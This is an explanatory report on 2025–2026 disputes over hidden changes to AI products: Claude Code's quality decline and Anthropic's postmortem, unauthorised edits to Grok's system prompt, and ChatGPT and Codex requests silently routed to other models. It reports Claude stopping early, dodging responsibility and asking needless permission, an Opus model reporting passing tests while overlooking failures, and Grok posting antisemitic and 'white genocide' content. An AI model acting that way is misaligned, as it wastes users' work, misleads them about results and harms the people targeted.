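On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip maker AMD, filed a long bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. According to VentureBeat (2026), she had analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. She argued that Claude had been reasoning far less since February and had begun editing code before reading enough of it.

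Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on April 6 and copied his answer into a Hacker News thread, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. He acknowledged two changes that affected how long Claude reasons. Opus 4.6 had been deciding for itself how much to think since February 9, and Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium in early March. A third change hid the reasoning from the screen, and Cherny said it did nothing else. A commenter who claimed to have written the bug report disagreed, writing that Anthropic had "switched thinking to be variable by load" and hidden the reasoning so that customers would not notice.

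Many users shared that suspicion, and the evidence for it was circumstantial. On March 26 an Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, had announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at peak hours, "to manage growing demand for Claude". *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) listed further signs of strain, including outages and fewer big data-centre deals than rivals had announced. It also cited a memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief said that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power, though OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source. Others suspected that Anthropic was diverting capacity to Mythos, its unreleased model. The company denied this to Axios, whose report, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, also raised the possibility that users had got used to Claude and begun to notice its flaws.

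Cherny replied "This is false" to the claim that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code. He pointed out that a pop-up in the program and the changelog, a public list of updates, had both announced the lower effort setting. On April 11 Shihipar said that Anthropic does not degrade its models to serve demand and had found no evidence for the strongest claims. His statement may well have been true as worded, but the day before, Anthropic had released a fix for a bug that made Claude forget its own reasoning.

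Anthropic gave a full explanation on April 23 in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* and reset every subscriber's usage limits. It blamed three changes to the product layer, which affected Claude Code, the Agent SDK (a kit for building other agents on the same software) and Claude Cowork, a more general agent built with that kit. The company said customers who sent requests straight to the API were unaffected.

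| Change | Shipped | Undone | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### How each change made Claude Code worse

The effort setting is a number that Claude Code sends with each request. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic found in tests that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so it made medium the default. Users could change it back with a short command, but most never did, even after Anthropic added reminders. People with the hardest problems therefore got less reasoning unless they knew to ask for more. Anthropic has since called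 this "the wrong tradeoff", and it used the same phrase in June about Fable 5's hidden safeguards. The reversal may not have reached everyone on April 7, because the changelog entry that VentureBeat describes covers API, cloud, Team and Enterprise customers but not individual subscribers.

The bug came from an attempt to save tokens. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers store a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, to avoid processing it again at every step, and discard the copy after a period of inactivity. A developer who comes back after more than an hour therefore has to pay for processing the whole conversation again. To make these restarts cheaper, Anthropic decided that Claude Code should drop the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping everything.

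Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code made the servers discard all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. For example, Claude might work out in the morning that it must not rename a database field because a billing program depends on the name. After an hour's lunch, the developer asks for a tidier layout. The files and messages are still in the conversation, but Claude's reason for leaving the field alone soon disappears, and it may well rename the field. If the developer sent a message while Claude was partway through a task, Claude lost the reasoning for that task too. Each deletion also made the cached copy of the conversation useless, so the servers had to process more text. Anthropic believes that this is why some users' limits drained so fast. The problem began on the same day that Anthropic tightened the limits at peak hours.

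The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Later, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests after each removal. On one test, the length limit had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic did not name the test or explain why shorter text hurt the coding.

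All three changes would have reduced the computing needed per task if they had worked as planned. Anthropic said it made them to improve speed, reduce wordiness and help users stay within their limits, but using fewer tokens also reduces the computing Anthropic has to do. The company acknowledged in a statement to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Saving computing power may therefore have been one of its motives. The bug itself could not have been a covert way to save computing power, because it increased the load.

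### Why Anthropic's own checks failed

Anthropic's tests had shown that lower effort caused a small loss of intelligence, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing because the tests were too narrow, and only a wider set revealed the drop.

Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of software tests all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, but many heavy users work that way all the time. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. An unrelated experiment that ran only for Anthropic's staff made the bug harder to reproduce. Another unrelated change, to how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed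 the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards Anthropic ran its own AI reviewer on the faulty code. Given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6, the model most complaints were about, did not.

The overlapping dates made the problems harder to separate. A developer who had set effort to high in March noticed no change until the bug appeared, while one who always started fresh sessions never encountered the bug. The complaints looked vague and inconsistent to Anthropic.

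### How good was the outside evidence?

Laurenzo had the strongest evidence because she had kept her logs. Claude Code deletes old session files by default, after 20 days according to the commenter who claimed to have written her report, so most people who thought Claude had been better in January could rely only on memory.

Some of her measurements are much stronger than others. Her estimate that reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February is weak, because Anthropic had begun hiding the reasoning that month. Cherny pointed out that the saved files would no longer contain the full text. He suggested that Claude itself had written the report from the logs and had probably mistaken missing text for a lack of reasoning. That objection doesn't apply to her counts of what Claude did. According to Claw Times, which credits The Register, the average number of times Claude read code before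 editing fell from 6.6 to 2. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026) reports that her count of the times Claude stopped early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to around 10 a day.

The rise in early March fits the lower effort setting. The February decline came before all three changes that Anthropic blamed, the earliest of which dates from March 4. Of the changes Cherny described, only the February 9 switch, which let the model decide how long to think, could have reduced reasoning that early, and Anthropic left it out of the postmortem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judged that the symptoms Laurenzo reported "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, which is fair for March but overstates the match for February.

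Her data also came from one team. A Hacker News commenter suggested that dozens of AI agents working at once had probably filled the team's codebase with tangled code, in which Claude would do worse. Laurenzo could have tested this by restoring a copy of the code from January and giving Claude the same tasks again. Her logs show that Claude's behaviour changed on her team's work, but without such a test they don't show how much of the change came from Anthropic.

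The most widely shared number was much weaker evidence. On April 12 BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy and second place to 68.3% and tenth. It called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" (deliberately weakened) the model. But Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, found that the first run used 6 tasks and the second used 30. On the 6 tasks common to both, the score went from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from a single result that nobody had repeated. (Calcraft was probably using a different score, since his 87.6% doesn't match BridgeMind's 83.3%.) If the scores are roughly comparable, Opus 4.6 averaged about 64% on the 24 added tasks, which would mean that the announced drop came mostly from harder tasks.

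A better-designed test was little help. The company MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks every day and publishes the pass rate, which varies a lot by chance. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the smallest change that would be statistically significant: about 13.8% for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8% for 350 tasks and 2.3% for 1,400. The length limit lasted four days, or 200 tasks, for which the threshold would be about 7%, so a 3% drop would not have been statistically significant. The caching bug would probably not have shown up either, because benchmarks don't normally leave a session idle for an hour.

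The tracker's results did not match the timing of the changes that Anthropic later admitted. Around late January, Hacker News user qwesr123 reported in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month, well before any of those changes. On April 6, while the effort setting was still low and the bug was still active, another commenter cited the same tracker as showing no problem.

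Two other figures in the press got more weight than they deserve. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but the figure means little without the tasks and the scoring method. Veracode, another security firm, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. The three models performed about equally badly, though Nolan reports the results as a sign of recent decline.

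Anthropic confirmed the change behind one complaint. A GitHub user examined nearly 120,000 requests logged on two machines and concluded that Claude Code's cache duration had dropped from an hour to five minutes in early March. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic replied that the company had made the change on purpose on March 6. He denied that it was a step backwards, because an hour-long cache costs more to create and does not always save enough to make up for it. VentureBeat notes that his reply doesn't confirm the user's claim that Claude Code had become more expensive overall. The logs recorded the cache duration, so nobody had to infer the change from the quality of Claude's answers.

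### When the servers were at fault

The faults of August and September 2025 were in the serving stack, so customers' logs could not have recorded them. Besides the routing error and the faulty shortcut for picking tokens, a misconfiguration that began on August 25 occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so an answer in English might include a Thai word. The misconfiguration affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

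*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) records that Anthropic publicly described the problem at the time as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic later calculated that about 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Both descriptions are accurate, because a small chance per request adds up over many requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the rate in early August, a developer who sends 50 has a 33% chance that at least one is misrouted, since 1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 0.33. In practice the requests were not independent, because a conversation that landed on a wrong server tended to stay there, so some people had a miserable week while their colleagues noticed nothing. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18%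 of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

Anthropic published a dated record in 2025, though only after the fact. Its status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) has timed updates for each stage of the investigation. An earlier notice, which Willison quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, gave the times of one fault as 17:30 on August 25 to 02:00 on August 28 UTC. Willison thought the notice remarkable because such complaints so often turn out to be unfounded.

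Anthropic promised better tests after the 2025 faults, including continuous checks on its live systems. Seven months later it apologised again, for faults in a different part of the system that its tests had also missed.

### Complaints after April

The accusations continued after the postmortem. A Reddit user said that instructions to be brief were still in Claude Code's system prompt after Anthropic claimed to have removed them, and InfoQ treated this as confirmed. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the 25-word and 100-word limits that Anthropic said it had withdrawn. Both accounts can be true if the prompt contained several such instructions.

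The hidden safeguards in Fable 5, which Anthropic had disclosed itself, came in June. In September complaints spread to new releases from several companies. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), from a site devoted to the drawbacks of AI, collected Hacker News posts from 1 and 2 September about Claude Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok and Perplexity. One user called a new Claude model "absolutely horrendous", and others defended it. Disappointment with a newly named model is not an accusation of secret change. Another user did allege that an Opus model had got worse, because it ran a set of tests, searched the output for the word "PASS" and overlooked the failures. Any version of a model might make that mistake once, so the anecdote is almost no evidence of whether Anthropic had altered Opus. Meanwhile, ChatGPT users were making the more specific charge that a different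 model was answering them.

### A dated log of settings and prompts

Anthropic's developer account said in April that "the models themselves didn't regress", as quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*. No outsider could hash the weights to confirm this, but nobody produced good evidence against it, and Willison accepted it. Two reports remain unresolved. One Hacker News commenter had noticed the same decline while using Claude through GitHub's Copilot, which none of Anthropic's three causes would explain, and the commenter who claimed to have written Laurenzo's report said that reasoning had collapsed even at maximum effort. It is still most likely that the weights stayed the same and that users were right that the product had got worse.

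If Anthropic had published a dated entry with a hash of the weights every time it changed a default setting, the handling of old reasoning or the system prompt, the March 4 entry would have shown the default effort changing from high to medium and the hash staying the same. A developer whose sessions went wrong on March 27 would have found an entry from the day before about deleting old reasoning. That entry would have described the intended change, not the bug, but it would have shown people where to look. The entries would also have helped Anthropic, which said that in 2025 it had no clear way to connect users' reports with its recent changes.

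Anthropic announced its change to the effort setting in both a changelog and a pop-up, yet many users still felt that it had acted behind their backs. Cherny dated the change to March 3, but the company's postmortem dated it to March 4. A log of defaults would also miss experiments. Cherny explained that Anthropic was testing different cache rules on subscribers, and that turning off usage reporting could put a user on a different rule. To settle such complaints, Claude Code would need to record the settings in force in each session file and keep those files for longer than a few weeks.

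The effort level and the instruction to discard old reasoning were both in the requests that Claude Code sent to the servers, so they could be recorded. After the postmortem, Anthropic mostly promised changes to its own procedures: more staff using the public version, wider tests for every prompt change, gradual releases and better internal tools for auditing prompts. It also opened an account on X to explain its decisions. One Hacker News commenter, quoted by InfoQ, had made a simpler request, that Anthropic "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed." Anthropic did not commit to that.

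The hash matters more than it did in April because the safeguards Anthropic disclosed for Fable 5 in June included light fine-tuning under the same name. Willison wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had made a point of not changing a model's weights without changing its version number.

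## Unauthorised changes to the Grok chatbot's instructions

The commenter who wanted Anthropic to tell users when its system prompt changed was asking for something that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had promised a year earlier. xAI makes Grok, a chatbot with its own website and an account, @grok, that replies to posts on Musk's social network X. Hidden instructions caused three incidents with Grok in 2025, and xAI began publishing its system prompts after the second.

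### The February instruction

In February 2025 several X users noticed that Grok's system prompt now included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made it without asking anyone. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

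Users could find the line because xAI did not try hard to hide the prompt. In a post that has since disappeared, Babuschkin wrote that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that people could see what it was asking Grok to do. The prompt also told Grok not to display the prompt's text, which he called a precaution against it appearing in answers by accident, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

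xAI's confirmation settled what the instruction was. Whether the employee acted alone is something only xAI could check. If Babuschkin's account is right, one person could rewrite the instructions of a public chatbot without a second person's approval.

### "White genocide" in unrelated conversations

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, 2025, someone at xAI edited the prompt that @grok used on X. (xAI wrote "PST", which is winter time, so the edit may have happened an hour later.) That day, Grok replied to questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service Max with remarks about "white genocide", the claim that South Africa's white farmers are victims of an extermination campaign. Musk has often repeated the claim, which the South African government strongly denies.

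Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within hours and that many of the replies were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday, May 15, it announced that "an unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violating company policy.

Some people had already worked out most of this from Grok's replies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, showed Grok a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?" Grok answered with a paragraph on white genocide. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that someone had clearly "hard-coded" the answer and made a mistake that caused it to appear too often. The subject came up whatever people asked, and the replies made nearly identical points, although a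 chatbot's answers normally vary.

Her inference was much safer than the ones developers drew about Claude Code, because they were looking for a modest decline in work that always varies. A chatbot almost never brings up South African farm attacks when someone shows it a picture of a dog. If one reply in 10,000 to such unrelated questions mentioned the attacks by chance, three replies in a row would do so about once in a trillion attempts.

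The replies could not show which part of the system had changed because, as Camargo proved, a change to the weights and an adjustment on top of them can produce identical answers. The speed of the change was a better clue, since a company can edit a prompt in a minute but needs longer to retrain a model. Before xAI's statement, the investor Paul Graham wrote that the behaviour looked like a bug from "a recently applied patch". The term "hard-coded" was slightly inaccurate, since by xAI's account Grok was following an instruction and composing each reply itself.

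The replies also could not show who made the edit. People were suspicious because the opinions matched Musk's, but a subordinate trying to please him might have written the same instruction without his knowledge. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* pointed out that xAI gave no names and little technical detail. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI also blamed the same edit when Grok later doubted that the Nazis killed six million Jews. An instruction about South Africa would not obviously cause that, and outsiders would need the full text of the edit to judge whether it did.

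### Asking Grok about its own instructions

When asked about its instructions, Grok recited one that covered its "responses, even if the query is unrelated", according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. WSVN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* quotes a later reply, written after xAI's announcement, in which Grok said that a "rogue employee" had changed its prompts. The second reply added no evidence, because Grok was responding to xAI's own post, which gave the company's explanation.

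A model can often copy out its system prompt correctly, because the prompt is part of the text it is processing. Grok did so in February. But a model can also make up a plausible prompt that reads just as fluently. A question such as "What were you told about South Africa?" can lead it to invent instructions on that topic. An operator can also instruct the model to keep the prompt secret. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University as saying that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts".

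Grok's answers about itself are even less reliable because it searches the web. In July 2025 xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and returned a joke name from a viral meme. That month Willison described a user who asked to see the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, the version on the $300-a-month plan. It refused, and when asked whether its prompt contained instructions not to reveal it, it answered yes. Willison then added two explanations other than secrecy: the interface might have failed to display the prompt's formatting tags, or Heavy might have been searching the web and finding the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. He concluded that outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

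When a chatbot recites its instructions, the text is better evidence if many people get the same odd sentence, word for word, in new conversations with search turned off. Invented text would vary from one conversation to the next. Even an accurate copy of the instructions doesn't show whether the model's weights were changed.

### Three remedies, and July

xAI's statement of May 15 promised three things. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that no employee could edit the prompt without review, since whoever made the May edit had got around the existing process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

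The first remedy, publishing the system prompts, was unusual among AI companies. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, listed only xAI and Anthropic as publishing prompts for their leading models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies published none. Anthropic's published prompts cover its chat apps but not the API, and they leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

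All three remedies were tested within eight weeks. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler, spread antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the line that day. Willison read the published file and guessed that this line and a neighbouring one had caused the posts.

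Four days later, xAI gave a different explanation. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code "upstream" of @grok had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engineers looked for the cause by removing instructions and comparing the results, and identified three lines. The first told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread to keep its replies engaging.

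Willison checked the prompt history that xAI had published and did not find the first line anywhere in it. The lines xAI blamed had reached Grok by another route, so the public record led a careful reader to the wrong lines. xAI called the lines it blamed "deprecated", meaning retired. It had either retired them before it began publishing its prompts in May or used them after May without publishing them, and the repository cannot show which.

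The timing favours xAI's second explanation. The published line changed over the weekend, and the trouble followed the Monday-night update, though this assumes that the published line went live when xAI posted it. The other two remedies did little. A rule requiring review of prompt edits may not catch a code update that pulls in an old prompt. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but the 16-hour run that started at 11 p.m. lasted until about 3 p.m. If the monitoring team was working by then, it took at least three hours to get the bot switched off.

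Outsiders also had reason to doubt that instructions were the whole cause. In its July 12 apology, xAI said the problem was "independent of the underlying language model" (The Hill, *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*). But the same day, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour by adjusting its instructions, and blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). The programmer Ian Bicking had already argued that a small prompt change does not turn other companies' models into Nazis.

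Both explanations can be partly right. xAI's experiment could show that Grok misbehaved with those three lines and stopped without them, but not that a better-trained model would have misbehaved too. Because xAI published the lines afterwards, anyone could have tested this by giving Grok and a rival model the same lines and the same hateful thread.

A lawsuit may eventually reveal more. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it fired him for repeated safety warnings. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim says he re-evaluated Grok's political bias after the July episode. His complaint concerns lax testing and doesn't establish which instructions Grok was given, but his lawyers can ask for internal records that the public has never seen.

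### What the edit history proves

The repository was more useful a week after the Hitler posts. Users had noticed Grok 4 searching X for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as Gaza, which looked like the result of another hidden instruction. xAI said instead that the model had no opinions of its own and had reasoned that it should find out what its maker thought. The company then published a new line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Willison could quote the line from the dated edit and see xAI's later changes to the wording of a related instruction.

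The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how New York Times reporters tested the old prompts. They put 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey to Grok through the API, each time with a system prompt from a different date. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly on government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The experiment isolates the effect of the published text well because the reporters could change the prompt without changing the model. It recreates what people saw on X only if the published prompts were the ones in use and the model behind the API matched the one behind @grok. By November the repository also listed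 text that xAI inserts ahead of some API requests.

GitHub stores files with a program called git, which records each edit as a commit containing the new text, a date, an author's name and the hash of the commit before it. If xAI rewrote an edit from May, the hash of every later commit would change, and anyone who had kept a copy could notice. GitHub counted about 500 copies of the repository in September 2026. The history is therefore good evidence of what xAI published, and in what order.

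The commit dates don't prove when a text was published, because whoever makes a commit can enter any date. Willison did this openly in 2026, when he turned Anthropic's published prompts into a git history with "fake git commit dates" so that he could browse the changes. Proving that a text was public on a given day requires an independent copy from that day, such as a blog post or an archived page. The committer can also enter any author's name. Even an accurate name would identify the person who uploaded the file, who might not be the person who ordered the change.

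The history also does not show that @grok used the text. In July 2025 xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to make every deployment update the repository automatically. xAI could then no longer blame forgetfulness for an outdated repository, but it would still control both the deployed prompts and the published copies. The published files are also templates that xAI's software fills in for each conversation, and the July fault was in the software. Showing that a server is running a published file requires evidence from the server itself, which is the subject of "Signed model files and servers that prove what they run".

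### A record that stopped in November 2025

The Future of Life Institute wrote in November 2025 that xAI "regularly releases the full text" of Grok's prompts. The regular releases soon stopped. On September 23, 2026, xAI's GitHub page still listed the prompt repository's last update as November 18, 2025, although the company had updated three other repositories that month. Prompts for newer models were available only in unofficial collections such as *System Prompts Leaks*, which listed one for Grok 4.2. By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat systems.

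xAI does still publish some instructions. In July 2026 it released the code of Grok Build, its coding agent, including the system prompt. The release arrived as a single commit, as Willison noted with regret, so readers got the current text and none of the edits that led to it.

Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing in the High Court in London over fake sexualised images of her that people made with Grok. Her lawyers allege that the system prompt told Grok it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). They also allege that xAI weakened its safety filters and, around January 9, moved a "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026)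 reported on November 20 that SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, has denied liability in its defence. By January 9 the public repository had not been updated for seven weeks, so it cannot establish which prompt was running then, but the company's internal deployment records could.

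## ChatGPT and Codex requests answered by a different model

In the autumn of 2025, some ChatGPT subscribers stopped believing that the model they had picked by name from a menu was the one answering them.

### GPT-4o and the safety router

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users demanded the older GPT-4o back, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. Subscribers who kept using GPT-4o found that some replies didn't sound like it. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, that a chat had got stuck on a version of GPT-5 that gave only basic answers and refused to discuss how the user looked in a photo.

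A change of style is weak evidence, as the Claude Code complaints showed. On September 27, someone posted better evidence on X from telemetry, the technical data an app exchanges with its maker's servers. According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's write-up, the data showed an "auto-switcher" sending messages to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had never documented.

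OpenAI confirmed the main point the next day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router might send it to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 built to take extra care. The router judged each message separately, and any switch was temporary. Turley did not give the share of messages or users affected, or mention the name gpt-5-chat-safety. Outsiders had only that name, which could refer to a separately trained model or to GPT-5 with a stricter system prompt.

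OpenAI had partly disclosed the router on September 2, when it announced that it would route conversations showing "acute distress". But The Decoder points out that Turley's description was far broader, covering any conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject. A subscriber who had read the September 2 post could reasonably have thought the routing would never apply to them.

TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the routing off and could not easily tell when it happened. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater". Turley responded that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked."

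Asking the model to name itself is a poor way to find out which model replied. Cai and colleagues showed that a system prompt can make a model misname itself, so the answer is only as reliable as what OpenAI's software tells the model. Because routing happens per message, the answer may also come from a different model than the earlier reply did. Suppose a user writes about a bereavement, gets an oddly formal reply, and asks "Which model are you?" The router could send that question to GPT-4o because it isn't emotional. GPT-4o would correctly answer "GPT-4o", and the user would wrongly conclude that it had written the earlier reply too.

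Turley's account doesn't obviously explain why the subscriber's chat got stuck, since the switch was supposed to be temporary. Support blamed the routing test, and the subscriber suspected a bug. Another possibility is that the classifier read the whole conversation and not just the latest message, in which case one sensitive remark near the top could have set it off every time. OpenAI later began sending the sensitive parts of chats to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, according to Sharma in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*. It still told users which model was answering only when they asked.

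### Codex and the cybersecurity flag

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex for Codex, its coding agent. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it could remove real bottlenecks for attackers. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026), published on February 5, described a way for security professionals to get fuller access.

A week later, a developer on the Pro plan found that Codex had become slower in the afternoon and had a "very different feeling". The developer turned on Codex's logs and posted an extract in *Ask HN* (2026). At 20:41 UTC on February 12, the log listed the model for a completed response as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. The developer verified their identity with OpenAI but reported that the switching came back.

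According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. The company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but never published a figure.

An accurate figure for rerouted traffic could still understate the effect on individual developers, because the early checks applied to whole accounts. If OpenAI had flagged one account in 200, about 0.5% of traffic would have gone to a different model, but each flagged developer would have lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex entirely. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

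OpenAI began rerouting Codex requests before it added notices. According to a message quoted on OpenAI's forum, in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company planned to add them to every version of Codex "to make users aware that they are being rerouted". They appeared first in a test release of the command-line program, with the other versions due a few days later. Until then, the only sign was the model name in the logs, which most developers don't read. By contrast, when a paying API customer raised the same kind of suspicion, OpenAI returned an error with the code cyber_policy, so the customer knew at once that something had blocked the request.

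By late April the notices were in place, but the classifier was still flagging harmless work. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, lists examples including login code, programs that handle browser cookies, and routine user interface cleanup. One banner warned of "possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses, but a developer could not tell from it that GPT-5.2 was now writing the code. A separate notice covered the rerouting. Vaughan also warned companies with audit duties that their sessions might run on a model they had not configured.

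OpenAI has since moved towards refusing requests or asking users before it switches models. In June, it showed some users a message that a request needed extra safety checks, and offered a retry with a faster model that "may be less capable". The July version of OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a delay, after which the user may or may not get an answer, and doesn't mention another model. In November, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the API, still described errors and suspended access.

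### How a router chooses

Companies don't publish their routing code, but their help pages show most of the decisions it makes.

The router first has to match the customer's choice to a specific model. The model behind "Latest" in ChatGPT's menu changes over time. In October 2026 OpenAI moved eligible users who had chosen "Latest" from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, while those who had explicitly chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed there. Unlike users who pick a named version, those who pick "Latest" have accepted such changes in advance.

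The customer may also have picked a router instead of a specific model. Willison explained that "GPT-5.1 Auto", another menu entry, only chose between two models, Instant and Thinking. In a later version, OpenAI warned that the app might not show brief reasoning when Instant passed a request to Thinking. On September 14, 2026, OpenAI stopped switching Plus and Pro chats from Instant to a thinking level, according to *ChatGPT Models Explained* (Leviim, 2026).

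According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, when a subscriber on the $200 plan uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort.

Then a classifier examines the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect risky tasks or harmful output. They check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so a web page that Claude opens can cause a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

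The remaining reason is load. On July 20, 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex was returning errors in GitHub's Copilot coding assistant, and GitHub (2026) announced on its status page that it was automatically rerouting traffic. The updates didn't specify whether the requests went to another model or to the same model on other machines, which matters to someone checking the results.

| Reason for the switch | Example | What the user can see |
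|---|---|---|
| Moving label | "Latest" changes from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 | The menu and help page |
| Usage limit | GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking | The published rule |
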